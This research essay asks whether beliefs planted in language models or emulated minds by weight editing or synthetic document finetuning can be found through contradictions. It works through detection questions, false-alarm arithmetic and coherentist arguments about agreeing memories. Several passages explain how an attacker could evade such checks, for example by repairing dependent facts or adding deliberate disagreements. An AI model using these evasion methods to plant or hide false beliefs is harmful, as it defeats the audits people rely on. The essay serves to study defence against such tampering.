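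Making the hypernetwork about twenty times larger and training it on over seven times as many examples raised the score on familiar kinds of question to 98.5%, but the score on entirely unfamiliar ones only rose from 17.7% to 17.8%. An attacker who knows what a checker will ask about could therefore prepare very well, at least on a small model, but would gain little on other subjects. Jacobson is also an easier case than Prince, because the model had no earlier beliefs about him for the planted ones to contradict.

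Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used RippleEdits to test five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, an edit correctly updated 62.5% of the dependent facts and wrongly changed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit's edits spread further than ROME's but also did more damage. Edits caused the most damage when the facts to be preserved lay close together in the model's internal representation.

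Huang and colleagues' own method uses logical rules to list the dependent facts. It then plans the changes to all of them together, limits the disturbance to nearby facts, and cancels the edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. In effect, this automates some of an attacker's repairs. They report gains of at least 7.0% over earlier methods. Even if that meant seven percentage points above the best of the five, an edit would still leave about a quarter of the dependent facts wrong.

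These figures look much better than Liu and colleagues' 12.7% for MEMIT, although both come from the RippleEdits benchmark. Liu and colleagues used a much smaller model, kept questions it could not have answered, and separated out those it could answer by copying. A score on this benchmark is hard to interpret unless we know which questions the researchers kept.

Two other studies from 2026 add limited evidence. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) generated questions automatically from patterns in a database and found performance gaps of up to 24% between edited facts and their supposed consequences, but it used versions of GPT-2 that scored very poorly even on the direct questions. Some of its rules are also doubtful. In one example, changing an actress's citizenship is supposed to change her husband's nationality. *Knowledge Editing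 for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. One got a third of the logical generalization questions right and another got half, but the comparison rests on only nine and eight edits, respectively.

So edits to the weights still leave a large gap between the edited fact and the facts that depend on it, at least in small models. Liu and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and GPT-J has 6 billion. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits spread better in larger models, so edits may spread better in today's leading models than these results suggest. Zhao and colleagues changed only GPT-4o's prompt, so their results don't settle this, but they do suggest that a strong model can work out many consequences of a false fact once it recalls the fact.

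### What a checker should ask

Rewording a question about the planted fact is a poor way to expose it, because edited models handle paraphrases and alternative names well. A checker should also avoid questions whose correct answer would be the planted word, since a shallowly edited model can pass them by repeating that word. For example, if someone has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may answer "Rome" when asked which city has Paris's most famous iron tower. Asking which river runs near the tower is better, because the attacker's edit did not contain that answer.

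Edits are even easier to detect with questions that need several facts, especially if the model has to answer immediately. Writing out its reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE before editing. After a ROME edit, reasoning nearly tripled the score, from 7.4% to 19.9%, because it gives the model a chance to recall the planted fact explicitly and then build on it. A checker who requires an immediate answer therefore sees a bigger difference between edited and unedited models.

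Other useful questions reverse a relation, especially one involving a famous subject, or ask about the same fact in another language. Negation is less useful than it seems, because a small model probably gives the same answer with or without the word "not" for true facts too. Qin and colleagues found that a fact and its negation share much of the same storage.

A checker can also ask about things that should not have changed. An edit that gives Prince a new brother should not affect the model's answers about his mother, but it easily can. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, call this unwanted damage a "ripple effect". They found that it mainly affects facts with similar internal representations, whether or not those facts are logically connected to the edit. Even the best editing method they tested severely damaged 16.51%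 of unrelated facts. Such errors may not contradict anything else in the model, so a checker would often need an outside record to notice them.

Unedited models also fail many of these questions. Zhong and colleagues used only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and it still got about 60% of the chained questions wrong before any editing. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has been edited. It would be stronger evidence if the model reasoned well about the Louvre and Notre-Dame but failed whenever a question depended on a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

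## Does an inconsistency show that a mind has been tampered with?

Minds contradict themselves even when nobody has tampered with them. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he hadn't noticed.

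Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, with different ones guiding him on different occasions. One fragment had the street running east to west, another had the railway running north to south, and both included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never drew absurd conclusions from them. When he finally put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. A checker who had questioned him earlier would have found a contradiction, although nobody had planted any of these beliefs.

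Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no finite mind can avoid inconsistency. People can think about only a few beliefs at a time, and they have to search their memory for the rest. In one of his examples, a man who knows that flames ignite petrol still lights a match to see whether his tank is empty. Testing a set of beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false also takes too long, because each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. Cherniak calculated that with 138 independent beliefs, a computer that tested each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years. Other methods are often much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

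Andy Egan went further in *Seeing and Believing* (2008), arguing that some minds would be better off divided even with unlimited processing power. If a mind automatically believes much of what it perceives, it will sometimes pick up false beliefs, and divisions stop these from influencing everything it does. By the same reasoning, divisions would limit the harm done by a planted belief, but they would also separate it from the beliefs that could expose it. An emulation of a human brain would presumably inherit such divisions, along with any contradictions the person already had.

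### How often do untouched language models contradict themselves?

Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, asked models for a fact and then asked the question in reverse. They tested whether the two answers agreed, not whether they were true, so a model that gave Berlin as the capital of Malta and then named Malta as the country whose capital is Berlin counted as coherent. Across 41 kinds of fact, GPT-2 was coherent 2% of the time, the BERT models about 10%, and the best T5 model 17%. When the prompt included a Wikipedia paragraph stating the fact, the BERT and T5 models scored between 31% and 50%.

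These models are old, and the scores probably make them look worse than they were. Many things are located in Bern, for example, and Youssef and colleagues could rule out only the alternatives listed in their data, so a model could be marked wrong for a sensible answer. One T5 model's score also ranged from 7% to 32% depending on the wording.

But a much larger model had similar trouble. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it a parent's name and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son when given her name. GPT-4 may sometimes have been withholding personal information, but Llama models not trained in how to treat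 such questions showed the same gap.

The main cause of the reversal curse seems to be the order in which a model reads the parts of a fact. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made a model about equally accurate in each direction. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure.

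This makes reversed questions less useful for detecting tampering. They expose many edits, but a model can fail them in the same way on an unedited fact that appeared in its training data in only one order.

Newer models can also be inconsistent about very simple logic. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short questions and reworded each in four ways, for instance by adding a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The best model, o4-mini, which reasons before answering, got all five right for 96.9%. Some of the failures came from excessive caution. With its reasoning setting turned up, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words like "all" and "some", and all 119 answers were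 wrong.

Other measurements also found plenty of inconsistency. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, scored models on whether their answers to several related questions could all be true together. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.94 when a logic program found the contradictions and prompted repairs. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined more than 100 million claims extracted from GPT-4.1 and reported that inconsistency was a major problem. Larger models do seem to be more consistent, as they passed checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025).

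### Contradictions that have an innocent explanation

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that studies like these often mistake something harmless for incoherence. A model may interpret an ambiguous question differently each time, or it may have no preference but have to choose anyway. They cite an experiment that forced models to choose between saving people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

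To avoid both problems, they wrote 175 clear questions with obvious or important answers, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. A second model then grouped the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread of positions by its entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. H is zero if every answer takes the same position, and e^H is the effective number of positions. Sixteen unmodified models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, which is close to perfect consistency.

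Models trained on one narrow kind of material were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code had an average H of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

Narrow training is one way to tamper with a model, and here it caused contradictions that the original model rarely produced, which is encouraging for anyone trying to detect tampering. But Graham and colleagues tested models with bad habits and slanted opinions, not planted facts. The two most incoherent models had also become worse at school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of the result. When the researchers mixed ordinary data into the training of two politically slanted models, consistency returned to normal. They ran only a few such trials, but an attacker could easily mix in ordinary data too, as Slocum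 and colleagues already do when they plant facts.

How often an unedited model contradicts itself therefore depends heavily on the questions. A model that rarely contradicts itself about drunk driving may do so constantly when asked to reverse facts about celebrities' parents. To judge whether a model contradicts itself unusually often, a checker needs to know how unedited models do on the same questions.

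### When is it a contradiction at all?

As the Downing Street example showed, it is often unclear what else should change when a belief is edited. Hase and colleagues list this among twelve unsolved problems with model editing, several of which would also be problems for anyone checking a mind for edits.

Inconsistency is harder to judge when the edited belief is stranger. If a mind is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock. No one can say what else such a mind should believe, so no one can judge whether its answers are consistent.

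What a mind should conclude from evidence also depends on its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to support it. If the apple is the last object left to check and you have found no raven that isn't black, you can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two reasonable minds can draw different conclusions from the same apple because they disagree about how many objects there are. A checker who didn't know this might wrongly call one of them inconsistent.

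Many connections between beliefs are only probabilistic. Learning that a newly discovered animal has a backbone should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but even experts could disagree about how much. Some claims are also too vague to test. A mind that says on Monday that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck" and denies it on Tuesday may have understood the phrase differently each time. And a sensible mind doesn't spend all its time looking for contradictions, because it has other things to do.

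### A test with a known right answer

Hase and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building a dataset from which they could calculate what a rational mind should believe. They generated sentences from 100,000 facts in Wikidata and added deliberate errors, so the same person might attend different universities in different sentences. Some facts also made others more likely. For instance, where people studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on these sentences.

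They then fitted a statistical model to the same sentences, to play the part of a rational mind that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its probability for a person's occupation combines the possible universities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

The sum runs over all the universities the person might have attended. If an edit changes the university, the formula gives the exact new probability of each occupation. In one case, the researchers edited the language model to believe that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't.

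The language model learned the new fact in every edit that should have changed its answers about dependent facts, but its accuracy on those dependent facts fell from 97% to 1%. A model that kept its old answers would score close to zero, because the researchers had selected cases where the right answer changed. So the edits had almost no useful effect on dependent beliefs.

But a coherence check could easily miss this failure. A graduate of San Salvador University can become a Hollywood producer, so the model's beliefs about Coates are unlikely together but don't contradict each other. The researchers knew the combination was unlikely because they had built the world themselves.

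Checks on simple logic were not much better at revealing the edits. In a consistent mind, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. The language model's probabilities missed this total by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards, and its errors with "and" and "or" didn't change. Editing did widen the gap between the probability the model gave a claim and the probability it gave the statement that the claim "is true", from 0.38 to 0.53, but this gap was already large before editing. The model was small and apparently never learned what the logical words meant. Edits might be easier to detect in a larger model, which might be more consistent to begin with.

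### Should we expect a language model to be consistent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether the demand for consistency even applies to language models. They start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. Suppose I'm not the head chef of a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with my imagining that I am, but if I believed it, my belief would be defective.

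A model that has only learned to predict text aims instead to match that text. Since its training text is full of contradictions, a model that matches it well should contradict itself too. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and isn't irrational when it is inconsistent. The demand for consistency does apply once developers have trained a model further to be truthful, as they do with most chatbots. An edit isn't a piece of reasoning, but the model should still be consistent afterwards, however it came to be in that state.

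Yet a chatbot also keeps much of what it learned from the original text, so a contradiction may only reflect disagreement among the people who wrote that text. Hofweber and colleagues say this is hard to determine for present models because their training text is too large for anyone to check for consistency. Anyone who finds a contradiction therefore has to consider both disagreement in the text and tampering. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so a contradiction in an emulation would be a little harder to explain without tampering, although Lewis came to hold inconsistent beliefs about an ordinary street and a railway.

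They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, which makes it possible to measure inconsistency by degree. A tester asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, as(p), and all those that disagree, ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and 0.6 that it isn't. These should add up to 1. We can score them by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The model scores 0.37 if the tower is in Rome and 0.97 if it isn't. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would score 0.245 and 0.845, which is better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that inconsistent credences can always be improved on in this way. So the inconsistency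 shows that the model has something wrong, but not which of the two credences is wrong.

### How many alarms would be real?

Some illustrative arithmetic shows what these difficulties mean for a checker. Suppose the checker asks ten related questions about each of a model's beliefs, and flags a belief if at least four answers contradict it. Untouched beliefs fail 10% of the questions and edited ones fail 50%, and each answer is independent of the others. If p is the failure rate, the chance of a flag is

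P(X ≥ 4) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to k = 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. This gives 83% for edited beliefs and 1.3% for untouched ones, which sounds like a good test.

But most beliefs in a mind are probably untouched. If one in 10,000 is edited, a million beliefs include 100 edited ones, and the checker flags 83 of them. It also flags about 12,800 untouched beliefs, so only about 0.6% of the beliefs it flags have been edited.

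An attacker can make edited beliefs much harder to detect by repairing some of the beliefs that depend on them. If the repairs cut the failure rate of edited beliefs from 50% to 15%, the test catches only 5% of them. The attacker only has to remove enough contradictions to make the planted belief look about as inconsistent as the others.

The checker could require more contradictions before flagging a belief. With a threshold of six, the test catches 38% of unrepaired edits, and 20% of the beliefs it flags have been edited. But this improvement depends on answers being independent, and natural failures tend to cluster. In Gu and Chen's tests, for example, GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning failed on 40 of the 50 sets of questions about "all" and "some", but on none of the 50 that required several steps of inference. Suppose that 2% of untouched beliefs are muddled and fail half their questions,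 just as edited ones do. Then, even with a threshold of six, only about 0.5% of flagged beliefs have been edited, because muddled beliefs far outnumber edited ones.

| Test on a million beliefs, 100 of them edited | Edited beliefs flagged | Untouched beliefs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more contradictions | 83 | 12,800 | 0.6% |
| Four or more, after the attacker's repairs | 5 | 12,800 | 0.04% |
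| Six or more | 38 | 147 | 20% |
| Six or more, if 2% of untouched beliefs are muddled | 38 | 7,700 | 0.5% |

Checking for contradictions works much better for following up a suspicion than for searching a whole mind. Suppose a tip-off narrows the search to a small group of beliefs, one in ten of which is edited. With the original threshold of four and no muddled beliefs, 88% of the flagged beliefs are edited.

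### What would make a contradiction better evidence?

An earlier copy of the mind would help a great deal, because the checker could ask it the same questions and drop any that it answered inconsistently. Suppose ten questions remain for each belief, and untouched beliefs now fail 1% of them while edited ones still fail 50%. If the checker flags every belief that fails at least four, it will flag 83 edited beliefs and about two untouched ones. Muddled beliefs no longer matter much, because most of their contradictions were already in the earlier copy.

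Comparing the two files would already show that something had changed, but the questions help locate the beliefs that changed. They don't rule out that the change came from learning, which can also leave a mind temporarily inconsistent. Lewis might have got his belief about the railway from a new map some time before he thought about what it implied for Nassau Street.

Without an earlier copy, the checker can look for several contradictions that involve the same claim. Lewis's three beliefs formed a single contradiction, and giving up any one of them would have removed it, so the contradiction didn't show which belief was at fault. Tom's planted belief that he has a brother, however, conflicts with his father's will, his mother's account of the family and his memories of growing up alone. Giving up that belief would remove every conflict, whereas rejecting the will would remove only one.

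An edit can concentrate inconsistencies around one subject. When Hase and colleagues changed a fact about one person, the model got related facts about that person wrong, while its accuracy on other people hardly changed. This supports looking for an edit about the Eiffel Tower by comparing the model's answers about it with its answers about the Louvre or Notre-Dame. The comparison should use subjects the model knows about equally well, because a model may also be inconsistent about a subject it knows little about.

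We still can't tell from a cluster of contradictions whether a belief was planted or is an honest mistake. If Tom had misread an old letter and concluded that his cousin in Cleveland was his brother, the same memories would conflict with the same belief. Asking him more questions about his family would show that the belief didn't fit with the rest of what he believed, but he would need the letter to find out how he came to hold it.

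## Does agreement among memories show that none was planted?

Suppose a more skilled surgeon than Dennett's gives Tom ten consistent memories of his brother. In one, the brother cuts his chin while teaching Tom to swim. In another, set years later, the scar is visible at the brother's wedding. Tom suspects that someone has tampered with him, but he reasons that although one memory could be wrong, ten that agree could hardly all be wrong. He hopes their agreement proves that nobody edited him, even though a contradiction would not have proved that somebody had.

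The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis, of the Nassau Street example) defended a similar argument in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He asked why we should trust our memories at all, given that any one of them might be wrong, though he wasn't concerned with tampering. He answered by comparing memories to witnesses.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each might be lying or mistaken, but there are so many false stories they could have told that it would be a great coincidence if several of them told the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his comparison with drawing the one white marble from a very large number, several times in a row.

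Agreement can be strong evidence even when each witness is wrong more often than right. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. The probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 30% if one witness names him, to 62% if two do, to 86% if three do and to 96% if four do.

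Laurence BonJour used the same example in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) to defend coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together rather than by resting on a special class of beliefs. He rejected Lewis's requirement that each report have some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they are all habitual liars. He applied this argument to beliefs that occur to us without inference, as perceptions do.

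### What agreement needs before it counts

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that Lewis was right on the usual definitions. The reason is easy to see when all the witnesses make the same claim, A. If E₁, E₂ and so on are their reports, and the reports are independent, then

odds of A afterwards = odds of A before × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not A) × …

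If a witness names Smith 10% of the time whether or not Smith is guilty, their testimony doesn't change the probability that Smith is guilty. If that probability starts at 10%, it is still 10% after twenty such witnesses independently name Smith.

BonJour's liars may be more credible than they appear, so they may not be the counterexample they seem to be. With ten suspects, a liar has nine false names to choose from. If a witness is as likely to lie as to tell the truth, an accusation against Smith is already good evidence against him. It would be worthless only if the witness were nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Roche suggests BonJour meant only that agreement can help when each report is more likely false than true, as in the example of the four witnesses. On that reading, BonJour and Lewis may not disagree. BonJour later gave up coherentism.

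How credible a single memory is matters a great deal, although Lewis thought we didn't need to know this so long as it had some credibility. If witnesses name the culprit 30% of the time, four who agree are enough to make Smith's guilt more than 95% probable, but it takes 49 if they name the culprit 11% of the time, which is barely better than chance. In *Can we trust our memories?* (2004), Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji found that Lewis was essentially right that agreement can't help reports with no credibility of their own. They also found that his stronger claim, that agreement can make memories credible enough to rely on, depends on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

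The other requirement is independence. Olsson counts reports as independent if, once we know whether the events happened, hearing one report doesn't help us predict the others. Lewis had already seen the need for something like this. He wrote that a story "fabricated out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel" is no evidence of fact, however well it fits together. If agreement were evidence without independence, unreliable witnesses could strengthen their testimony by meeting beforehand to make their stories match.

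The surgeon who wrote Tom's ten memories could make them agree, just as a novelist can make the details of a story agree. An attacker who uses synthetic document finetuning can do the same, since one universe context can produce tens of thousands of documents that agree about a false fact. Because these documents share a source, it would be a mistake to count each one as independent evidence.

Memories are not fully independent even in a mind that nobody has edited. Someone who seems to remember one thing, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to "remember" other things that fit it. This is one of Olsson's main objections to Lewis, according to a review of his 2005 book *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

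Michael Huemer rejects Olsson's definition of independence. He published an early version of the proof against BonJour in 1997, but later decided that it had defined independence wrongly. He prefers a condition on which a second report is more likely to match the first if what they report is true. Two reports that provide no evidence separately can then provide some together. But this would not help Tom, because the surgeon made the false memories match at least as well as true ones would.

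Even when sources are credible and independent, a checker can't score how well a set of memories fits together and use that score alone to tell how likely they are to be true. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), treat coherence as whatever makes us more confident in reports from independent and partly reliable sources, other things being equal, and show that no single measure of coherence always does this. Their proof uses two sets of three claims. One set is more likely to be true if the sources are not very reliable, and the other is more likely if they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is some level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be true. Olsson proved a similar result in another way. Each proof needs only one exception, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations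 by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the measures in the literature.

### One author, many memories

An illustrative calculation shows how much damage even a small chance of a common author does. Let t be the chance that one attacker wrote all n of a mind's memories of some event, in which case they all report that it happened. Let p be the chance that an honest memory reports an event that happened, and q the chance that it reports one that didn't. Honest memories are independent of one another. If all n memories report the event, the likelihood ratio is

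[t + (1 − t)pⁿ] / [t + (1 − t)qⁿ]

This is how many times more probable such agreement is if the event happened than if it didn't. The table uses t = 0.01, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. The last column assumes a 50% prior probability that the event happened.

| Memories that agree | Ratio if planting is impossible | Ratio with a 1% chance of an attacker | Chance that an attacker wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
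| 1 | 9 | 8 | 2% |
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 3% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 5% |
| 30 | more than 10²⁸ | 5 | 32% |

Agreement strengthens the case at first because it makes coincidence unlikely. If the event didn't happen, an unplanted memory records it 10% of the time, but three unplanted memories all record it only 0.1% of the time. So if three memories agree on a false event, an attacker is a much more likely explanation than three separate mistakes. More agreement can't make the attacker less likely, so the bottom of the fraction stays close to 0.01.

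But the top of the fraction keeps shrinking as memories are added, because honest memories are sometimes wrong. If the event did happen, three honest memories all record it 73% of the time, ten do so 35% of the time and thirty only 4%. An attacker's memories always agree in this model, so the longer a run of perfect agreement is, the more likely it is to be an attacker's work. An attacker's memories give Tom no evidence about what happened, so thirty memories that agree are weaker evidence than one.

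With the same numbers, memories that a single author may have planted are not independent. If the event never happened, the chance that a given memory indicates it did is 11%. That chance rises to 92% if three other memories also indicate it, whereas it would stay at 11% if the memories were independent.

Rarer attacks delay the decline but don't prevent it. If t, the chance of an attacker, is one in a million, the ratio peaks at about 435,000 with seven memories and falls to about 42,000 with thirty. The ratio cannot exceed 1/t however many memories agree, so if t is 1%, the limit is 100.

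### Agreement that is too good

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies the same mathematics to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses to staged crimes. In its model, a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But a few line-ups are so biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the case is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are less convincing than three.

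Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict him. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In the line-up model, if 23 witnesses all identified the same suspect, the probability of guilt would be barely above 50%. The comparison is loose, because judges who have heard the same evidence should agree more often than witnesses to a crime.

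The more often honest memories agree, the less suspicious perfect agreement should seem. *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) reports that Derek Abbott, who worked on the line-up study, would expect witnesses whom the suspect had held hostage for a month to all agree about who the kidnapper was. In the calculation above, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ratio for thirty memories from 5 to 74. If p is 1, the ratio never falls.

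It isn't suspicious that all Tom's memories place his childhood home on the same street. Ten memories of one afternoon, recalled years apart, would be more suspicious if they agreed on every word of a conversation. But if a digital mind kept exact recordings of its experiences, perfect agreement among its memories would not be a sign of an attacker.

Looking for suspiciously perfect agreement works only on attackers who don't think to plant a few memories that disagree. In the simple model, a single dissenting memory would prove that the attacker hadn't written the whole set, so the ratio would be about 43 million if nine memories out of ten supported the event, compared with 36 if all ten did. But suppose the attacker imitates the mistakes found in genuine memories, so that 27 of 30 planted memories support the event and three don't. The ratio is then almost 100, so Tom has much better reason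 to believe in the event than if the attacker had made all 30 agree.

Agreement can still be evidence that no memories were planted if attackers are bad at producing it. Edits to language models often fail to spread to related facts, so consistent answers to related questions are some evidence against a crude edit. Suppose an attacker's ten memories would all agree only 5% of the time. Honest memories in the example all agree about 17% of the time, allowing for the even chance that the event never happened. Finding that all ten agree would then reduce the chance of an attacker from 1% to about 0.3%. It would not help rule out an attacker whose memories always agree.

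### What if attackers mostly plant lies?

The calculation assumes that an attacker is equally likely whether or not the event happened. That seems wrong for most attacks, since someone who wants Tom to believe a true thing can usually just show him the evidence. Let t₁ be the chance that an attacker wrote the memories if the event happened, and t₀ the chance if it didn't. The ratio becomes

[t₁ + (1 − t₁)pⁿ] / [t₀ + (1 − t₀)qⁿ]

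and as n grows it approaches t₁/t₀ instead of 1. Suppose that attackers plant only false memories, so t₁ is 0, and keep t₀ at 0.01. The first few memories count for almost as much as before, and three still give a ratio of about 66. But from the forty-fourth memory onwards, the ratio is below 1, so unanimous agreement is evidence that the event did not happen. With sixty memories, agreement is more than five times as probable if the event is false.

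A common author can also be honest, as a clinic might be when it restores an emulated patient's lost memories from diaries and photographs. If four-fifths of the memories that such clinics write are true, and the event was as likely as not beforehand, the ratio settles at 4. Gunn and colleagues make the same point with a test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. When the clay is contaminated, the test tends to give the result "British" wherever the pot was made. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, an endless run of "British" results leaves an 80% probability that the pot is British.

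The calculation also assumes that t is the same for any number of memories, although thirty may be harder to plant than three. With these values of p and q, the ratio eventually falls only if each extra memory reduces the chance of a single author by less than 10%. If each one halves that chance, the ratio is about 18,000 for ten memories and keeps rising as more are added. Large sets of matching memories would be reassuring if they were hard to write, but an attacker with a program that generates them would probably find the thirtieth as easy as the third.

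The assumption that honest memories are independent makes agreement look more useful than it is. If every later memory copied the first, thirty would provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio would stay at 8. Real memories presumably fall between copying and independence, so the peak of 67 is probably too high even if the assumed chance of an attacker is right.

Tom would therefore learn more from a memory the surgeon could not have written than from another of his own. If he has thirty memories of his brother's wedding, the ratio in the original calculation is only 5, and a thirty-first lowers it slightly. If nobody could have edited his mother's memory of the wedding, and it is as accurate as his unedited ones, her answer multiplies the ratio by nine.

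## Do more thorough edits still leave contradictions?

ROME and MEMIT change a fact but not the facts that depend on it. The surgeon who gave Tom ten matching memories was more thorough. An attacker can do the same to a language model with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), because the documents can describe the consequences of the false fact as well as the fact itself. If they cover enough of those consequences, a coherence check may find no contradictions.

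Researchers developed this method to make AI safer. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with false information. The paper also suggested planting beliefs that would lead a model with harmful goals to do something its developers could detect. Its tests suggested that SDF could plant all but the most implausible beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted among researchers who deliberately build misbehaving models to study them.

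### Planting 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues followed this work with harder tests using 24 false facts, which they sorted into four classes by how plausible they should be to a model. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (9 facts) | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
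| Subtle (5 facts) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on close inspection |
| Before the cutoff (5 facts) | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | Reports of a particular event |
| After the cutoff (5 facts) | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing, because its training data ended earlier |

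The claims that cakes bake at 450°F and that some honeybees break the sound barrier both count as egregious. An inverse-cube law of gravity is especially hard to reconcile with other knowledge. Under it, a slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it, so the law conflicts with much of what a model has learned about the solar system. The universe context can resolve only some of these conflicts in advance.

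The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, usually planting one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was prompting, for which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive prompts per false fact and the researchers used the most effective one. The other was AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method, which they used to apply every clause of the universe context as a separate edit.

AlphaEdit therefore received many of the repairs that earlier tests of such methods had left out, but it still did badly, often planting one part or one consequence of the false story without connecting it to the rest. Planting each claim in several different wordings didn't reliably help. Slocum and colleagues think the format of the edits partly explains this. An edit stating that "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer sentence ties the new information to its own wording instead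 of to the subject. An attacker who makes repairs one at a time may therefore end up with separate falsehoods that don't support one another.

### From the oven to the maintenance budget

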